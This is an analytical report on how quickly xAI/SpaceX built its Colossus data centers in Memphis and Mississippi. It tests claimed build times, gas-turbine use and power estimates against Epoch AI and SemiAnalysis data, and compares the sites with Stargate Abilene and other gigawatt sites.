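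The people most exposed live in several historically Black neighborhoods nearby, where asthma rates were already high and life expectancy low. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and Lockwood notes that the area had exceeded the federal ozone standard for three years in a row before 2024. SELC estimated that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, though the actual amount depends on how many ran and for how long. The city tested the air in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but SELC objected that the city had not measured ozone. A brief test also can't show much about a year of exposure.

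xAI replies in *Why we chose Memphis* that the 15 permitted turbines would make the site "the lowest emitting facility of its type in the United States". Even if that is right, it does not answer the complaint about the earlier, unpermitted turbines. The chamber's defense is that the turbines kept Colossus from endangering residents' power supply while xAI studied how the computers draw electricity. This is also incomplete, because xAI could not have run 100,000 GPUs from the grid with a 50 MW substation. With the turbines, xAI did not have to wait until May 2025, but the neighbors bore part of the risk.

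### When the 122 days began and ended

Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that xAI had brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online that weekend, and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days." Counting back 122 days from 1 September gives a start date of 2 May. xAI's timeline supports this, since it also starts in May, with "groundbreak". And 276 days from 2 May is 2 February 2025, which fits the company's date for the doubling.

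But Musk had already said on 22 July that training had begun. If the 122 days ended then, they started on 22 March, less than two weeks after Townsend's pitch. Forbes gives these dates some support, reporting that construction began "almost immediately" after the March deal, as does the newsletter *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, which says the cluster came online in July. The chamber gives another finish date, 8 August, which it describes as 122 days after the announcement, but it announced the project on 5 June, 64 days earlier.

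The count from early May to about 1 September is the most likely one. Kennedy visited in August, when crews were still working on the site, so the July date was probably the first training run on part of the cluster. If so, the 122 days leave out the site search, the lease and perhaps six weeks of early work. Other choices of start and finish give quite different build times:

| Start | Finish | Days |
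|---|---|---|
| Public announcement, 5 June 2024 | Cluster online, about 1 September 2024 | 88 |
| xAI's "groundbreak", about 2 May 2024 | Cluster online, about 1 September 2024 | 122 |
| Pitch to Musk, 10 March 2024 | First training, 22 July 2024 | 134 |
| Pitch to Musk, 10 March 2024 | Cluster online, about 1 September 2024 | 175 |
| xAI's "groundbreak", about 2 May 2024 | 150 MW from the new substation, 1 May 2025 | 364 |

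(*The Factory That Changed Everything* dates the first sign of the project in public records to 1 December 2023. That was around the time Phoenix bought the factory and months before Musk heard the pitch, so it is a poor start date for xAI's work.)

Even 175 days is less than a third of the 18 months that suppliers had quoted, so Musk's claim to unusual speed doesn't depend on choosing the most flattering dates.

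It is doubtful that all 100,000 GPUs were running at once on 22 July. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would have needed 130 MW, and the grid supplied only 8 MW in July, enough for about 6,000 of them. Generators would have had to supply the other 122 MW, and they had been arriving for only a few weeks. Even at its 50 MW limit, the old substation could have powered only about 38,000 GPUs.

The September claim is easier to believe. With 50 MW from the grid, xAI needed about 80 MW more, which five of the larger turbines could provide. A reporter saw more than a dozen generators burning gas that month, but their sizes varied, so this doesn't prove the whole cluster had power. Kennedy found all four halls running when he returned later in 2024. The 200,000 GPUs of February 2025 would have needed about 260 MW if each used as much power as the first ones. Most of that had to come from gas, and the 35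 turbines that SELC counted in March could plausibly have supplied it.

### How the figure became a benchmark

Nvidia's Jensen Huang did much to spread the figure. He called Musk "superhuman" for the build, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk's xAI to double Colossus AI supercomputer power*. Nvidia said that it built Colossus together with xAI, and that systems of this size usually take "many months to years". Huang knows the industry well, but he was praising a large customer, and Nvidia was using the project to advertise its networking equipment.

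The venture capital firm BOND then used the number as a general measure of how fast data centers can be built. In *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it compared the 122 days with the 234 days it takes to build an average American house, and calculated that Colossus had the floor area of 418 houses.

The comparison is unfair because xAI's 122 days cover the conversion of an existing building, as BOND says in its own note. The 234 days cover the construction of a new house from the start of site work, including the foundation, frame and roof. A renovation would be a better match. Builders also have little reason to put hundreds of people on one house, whereas xAI had billions of dollars of chips it could not use until they were plugged in. SpaceX's comparison with a two-year project on undeveloped land also sets new construction against a conversion, although the prospectus mentions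 the existing shell.

BOND also called the result "a fully-operational data center". Colossus was training models in September 2024, but it depended on temporary generators and still lacked the substation it needed. The build took about a year if counted to the day the first phase got its 150 MW from the grid.

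## Colossus 2 compared with Stargate Abilene and other gigawatt sites

xAI's second Memphis site is a better test of how fast a company can build at gigawatt scale. It has about seven times the power of the first 100,000-GPU cluster, and outside researchers have followed it from the start. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date the project to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet and two adjacent plots. They write for SemiAnalysis, the firm that had judged Musk and Altman both partly right about Stargate. The most detailed public timeline is Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which relies mainly on satellite images and begins a week earlier, with land clearing beside the warehouse.

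| Date | Days since land clearing | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | 0 | None |
| 19 October 2025 | 233 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 402 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | 472 | 946 MW |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 727 | 1,531 MW |

By late November 2026, the reported figure was 1,246 MW. This figure is harder to check because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gave 946 MW on 6 November.

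### How Epoch estimates power from satellite images

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site can't run more of them than it can cool. Epoch counts and measures the chillers and fans in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the IT power from that. On 8 September 2025, for example, it counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW.

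Estimates of cooling capacity from overhead images are imprecise mainly because the images don't show how fast the fans are set to run. Epoch AI says the true capacity could be half or double its estimate, although its estimates have been within a factor of 1.5 wherever it could check them. When Epoch knows the type and number of chips at a site, it calculates power from what each server draws, which is more reliable. Overall, it expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW.

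Epoch's figures for this site also rely partly on information from SpaceX. Epoch matched the first two increases to clusters described in the prospectus: about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, drawing 210 MW, and then 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips, drawing 220 MW. The jump to 946 MW assumes that SpaceX completed a planned expansion of at least 220,000 more chips by mid-June. Epoch found enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough generation for about 900 MW, so the expansion probably happened roughly on time. But these estimates of what the site could run don't show that every chip was switched on.

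### What the 91 and 64 days leave out

In its prospectus, SpaceX reports much shorter build times of 91 days for the first Colossus 2 cluster and 64 days for the second. It gives no starting date for the 91 days, but the count clearly doesn't start with land clearing, which came 233 days before Epoch's date for the first cluster.

Counting back 91 days from 19 October gives 20 July 2025. Musk posted a picture that month of racks already in the building, so SpaceX probably started counting when it began to install computers. It can't have started with the warehouse purchase, because 91 days from 7 March would have ended on 6 June, and the turbines were still not fully connected in September. The 64 days fit the same explanation. Counting back from 6 April gives 1 February 2026, and by 13 January the new cooling equipment for that cluster was almost complete. (Both starting dates are rough.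 Epoch can only date a change to the image that shows it, and each cluster may have been running for some weeks by then.)

If this is right, the prospectus's two-year benchmark is an even worse comparison here than it was for the first Colossus, because the 91 days may cover little more than filling a finished hall with computers. The 233 days are a fairer number and still impressive.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used yet another count, writing that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Their six months ended on 22 August 2025, when xAI had installed about 200 MW of cooling but could not yet power it fully. About seven and a half months passed between the purchase of the warehouse and the first running cluster, half of Abilene's 15 months.

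### Gas turbines in Mississippi

xAI built this quickly partly because it did not wait for the grid. In mid-2025 it bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about six miles from the data center, and began filling the site with gas turbines, many of them rented. Power lines carry the electricity back into Tennessee. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* describes the purchase as a way around the opposition to more gas generation in Memphis. Seven turbines, with about 245 MW between them, were operating that September. By July 2026 Mississippi regulators counted 69, and the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW, as Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, reports. Few power plants in the state are larger.

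The company had a strong financial reason to hurry. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 to $12 million a year per megawatt, so 946 MW could bring in $800 to $950 million a month. SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion. At Cleanview's estimated rate, the site's revenue could cover that price in under three months, before other costs.

Mississippi lets mobile equipment run for up to a year without an air permit, and it counts these turbines as mobile because they sit on trailers. SELC, the legal group that opposed the Memphis turbines, argues that federal law treats them as stationary because they can't move under their own power. In April 2026 the NAACP, SELC and another legal group, Earthjustice, took the dispute to court under the Clean Air Act. They thought Southaven had 33 turbines, but the regulator later confirmed 46. When the NAACP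 asked in May for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. Gaffney describes a constant drone that gets through a $7 million sound wall and keeps children who live beside the plant awake. Gaffney also describes a family who don't think they could afford to move.

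Mississippi separately granted a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 GW. SELC appealed, but the state upheld the permit. SpaceX then agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines within a year, starting in August, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026). ServerNews points out that residents may notice little change, since they will still live beside the 41 permanent gas turbines.

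The agreement also leaves SpaceXAI short of power. Epoch usually assumes that facility power is 1.4 times IT power at sites not run by the biggest cloud companies, so 946 MW of computers need about 1.3 GW. The permanent turbines can't quite supply that, let alone any expansion.

### Batteries and the grid connection

SpaceXAI has also installed many batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026, and SemiAnalysis reported in November that the company was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage at Colossus 2. Fully charged, that storage could run a 1.3 GW site for about four and a half hours. It would cover a turbine failure or a brief shortage, but the batteries still need a power source to charge them.

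The missing power is supposed to come from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region. Musk posted on 29 November 2026 that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts, which "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News looked for confirmation from TVA or the Memphis utility and found none (*SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026).

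TVA's own news release about its August board meeting is much vaguer. It lists the approval of a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts" without naming the customer (TVA, 2026). The Memphis Commercial Appeal identified the customer as an affiliate of SpaceXAI, and a TVA official told the paper that SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers itself. The 100 MW minimum is consistent with Musk's figure but only weakly supports it, because his figure is up to ten times larger. A gigawatt would take almost a quarter of the 4,120 MW of new capacity that TVA is building for its whole region. Musk didn't say when the power would start to flow.

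### Abilene and other sites on the same milestones

Epoch compares sites on three milestones: the start of construction, first operation, and reaching 1 GW of facility power. It dates the start of construction from visible land clearing or building work, and first operation from evidence of running equipment. When it has no better evidence, it assumes that first operation comes 150 days after the roof is complete.

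In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the sites it tracked took or would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch expected five sites to reach 1 GW between January and July 2026, and all five were probably late. The table shows four of them, with approximate dates.

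| Site | First operation | 1 GW expected | 1 GW reached | IT power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | September 2025 | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | January 2026 | About March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | October 2025 | May 2026 | Probably not yet | Under 824 MW |

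At a ratio of 1.4, Colossus 2 had about 690 MW of facility power in April and 1.3 GW in June. It passed 1 GW between 13 and 16 months after land clearing, but xAI had planned on 12. The same ratio gives Abilene about 1.15 GW in November. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power by date show the site with only half its present capacity in May and the rest due on 1 November, so Abilene was probably three or four months late.

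The dates for the other two sites are less certain. New Carlisle's comes from assuming that its computing power and electrical capacity grew in proportion. For Prometheus, Epoch's usual ratio of total power to IT power for the big cloud companies is 1.2, which would put any site with less than 824 MW of IT power below 1 GW in total. The fifth site, Microsoft's in Fayetteville, was already a borderline case and had probably missed too, for the same reason.

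If Abilene took 15 months to reach first operation in September 2025, its construction began around June 2024. From that start, it took about two years and five months to reach 1 GW, roughly twice as long as Colossus 2. So xAI was faster than Stargate's builders, by about the same margin at 1 GW as at the first cluster. But Epoch's figures suggest that New Carlisle reached 1 GW a month or more before Colossus 2, which SemiAnalysis had called the world's first gigawatt data center.

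### Whether other companies could build as fast

SemiAnalysis has made the strongest public case that Memphis shows what is possible elsewhere. SpaceX had said it would add 10 GW of data center capacity in 2027, and by November 2026 had raised that to about 13 GW. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, call this possible, though they note that it would roughly equal everything Google built between 1999 and 2026. They count 3.6 GW already under construction and say they have identified more than 9 GW in total, some of it at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket site in Texas. SpaceX also plans a Colossus 3 in Arizona, where it says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

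The most important evidence concerns new buildings, since critics could say that xAI only refitted a factory for the first Colossus. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a new building in Memphis, jokingly named MiniHard, would take about five months, and another just across the state line in Mississippi about four. If SpaceX can put up a building that fast, it doesn't need to find an empty one. Other companies have copied one part of its method, on-site power generation, according to Cleanview.

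The article repeatedly advertises SemiAnalysis's paid forecasts. That doesn't make them wrong, but the firm's record on Colossus 2 is mixed. It correctly predicted that the site would grow very quickly but was too optimistic about when. Bisnow took SemiAnalysis's September 2025 report to mean that the site could reach a gigawatt three months later, but in January 2026 only the first 239 MW cluster was running.

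The five-month figure covers only construction. A new building might not start computing for several more months, given Epoch's usual figure of 150 days from roof to first operation. xAI also built Colossus 2 quickly in large part because it used existing buildings. It began with a warehouse built in 2023 and added a former logistics warehouse in Southaven, while Abilene's developer built from the ground up. No other gigawatt site in Epoch's data has come close to this speed with new buildings alone, and SpaceX has not yet shown that it can.

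The supply of turbines is another limit. In September 2025 xAI accounted for 67% of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine rental company, which had only about 425 MW left to offer. Ten companies could not all rent that much of a supplier's fleet. They would also need regulators as accommodating as Mississippi's, and neighbors who tolerate the noise or can't stop it. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of homes near the site to deal with noise complaints and to house construction workers. A company can do that in a few neighborhoods, but doing it at every site would be expensive.

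Chips may be the hardest limit. Colossus 2 has computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same computing power per gigawatt, another 13 GW of IT power would need the equivalent of about 15 million, as many as Epoch estimated the whole world had received by late 2025. Suppliers make far more now, and some of the 13 GW may be facility power, but SpaceX would still compete for those chips with every other large AI company.

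Even SemiAnalysis counts just over 8 GW of generation under Musk's management for more than 9 GW of data centers, and it says that SpaceX often finds the power for a site after construction has begun. This worked in Southaven, but it led to lawsuits and an agreement to remove the turbines. Colossus 2 grew fastest between April and June 2026, when it added 456 MW in 70 days. To add 13 GW in a year and a half, SpaceX would need three or four sites growing at that pace the whole time. A large part of the 13 GW will probably arrive after 2027, though the plan is not physically absurd.

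### Musk's forecast for December 2026

In early December Musk forecast that IT power at Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days. Doubling from 1,246 MW would give about 2.5 GW by early January 2027. Epoch projected 1,531 MW for late February, and the November figure falls close to a straight line between that projection and Epoch's June estimate.

Epoch's projection is much more likely to be close. The site's IT power has roughly doubled twice before, but the faster doubling took 70 days and started from only 490 MW. Doubling again in 30 days would mean adding about 42 MW a day, more than six times the previous best. SpaceXAI may already have many chips installed without power, and a new grid connection could bring many of them online at once. But 2.5 GW of computers would need about 3.5 GW of facility power. The 69 temporary turbines and all of Musk's promised gigawatt from TVA would supply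 less than 2.8 GW, even if SpaceX has not yet removed any turbines.
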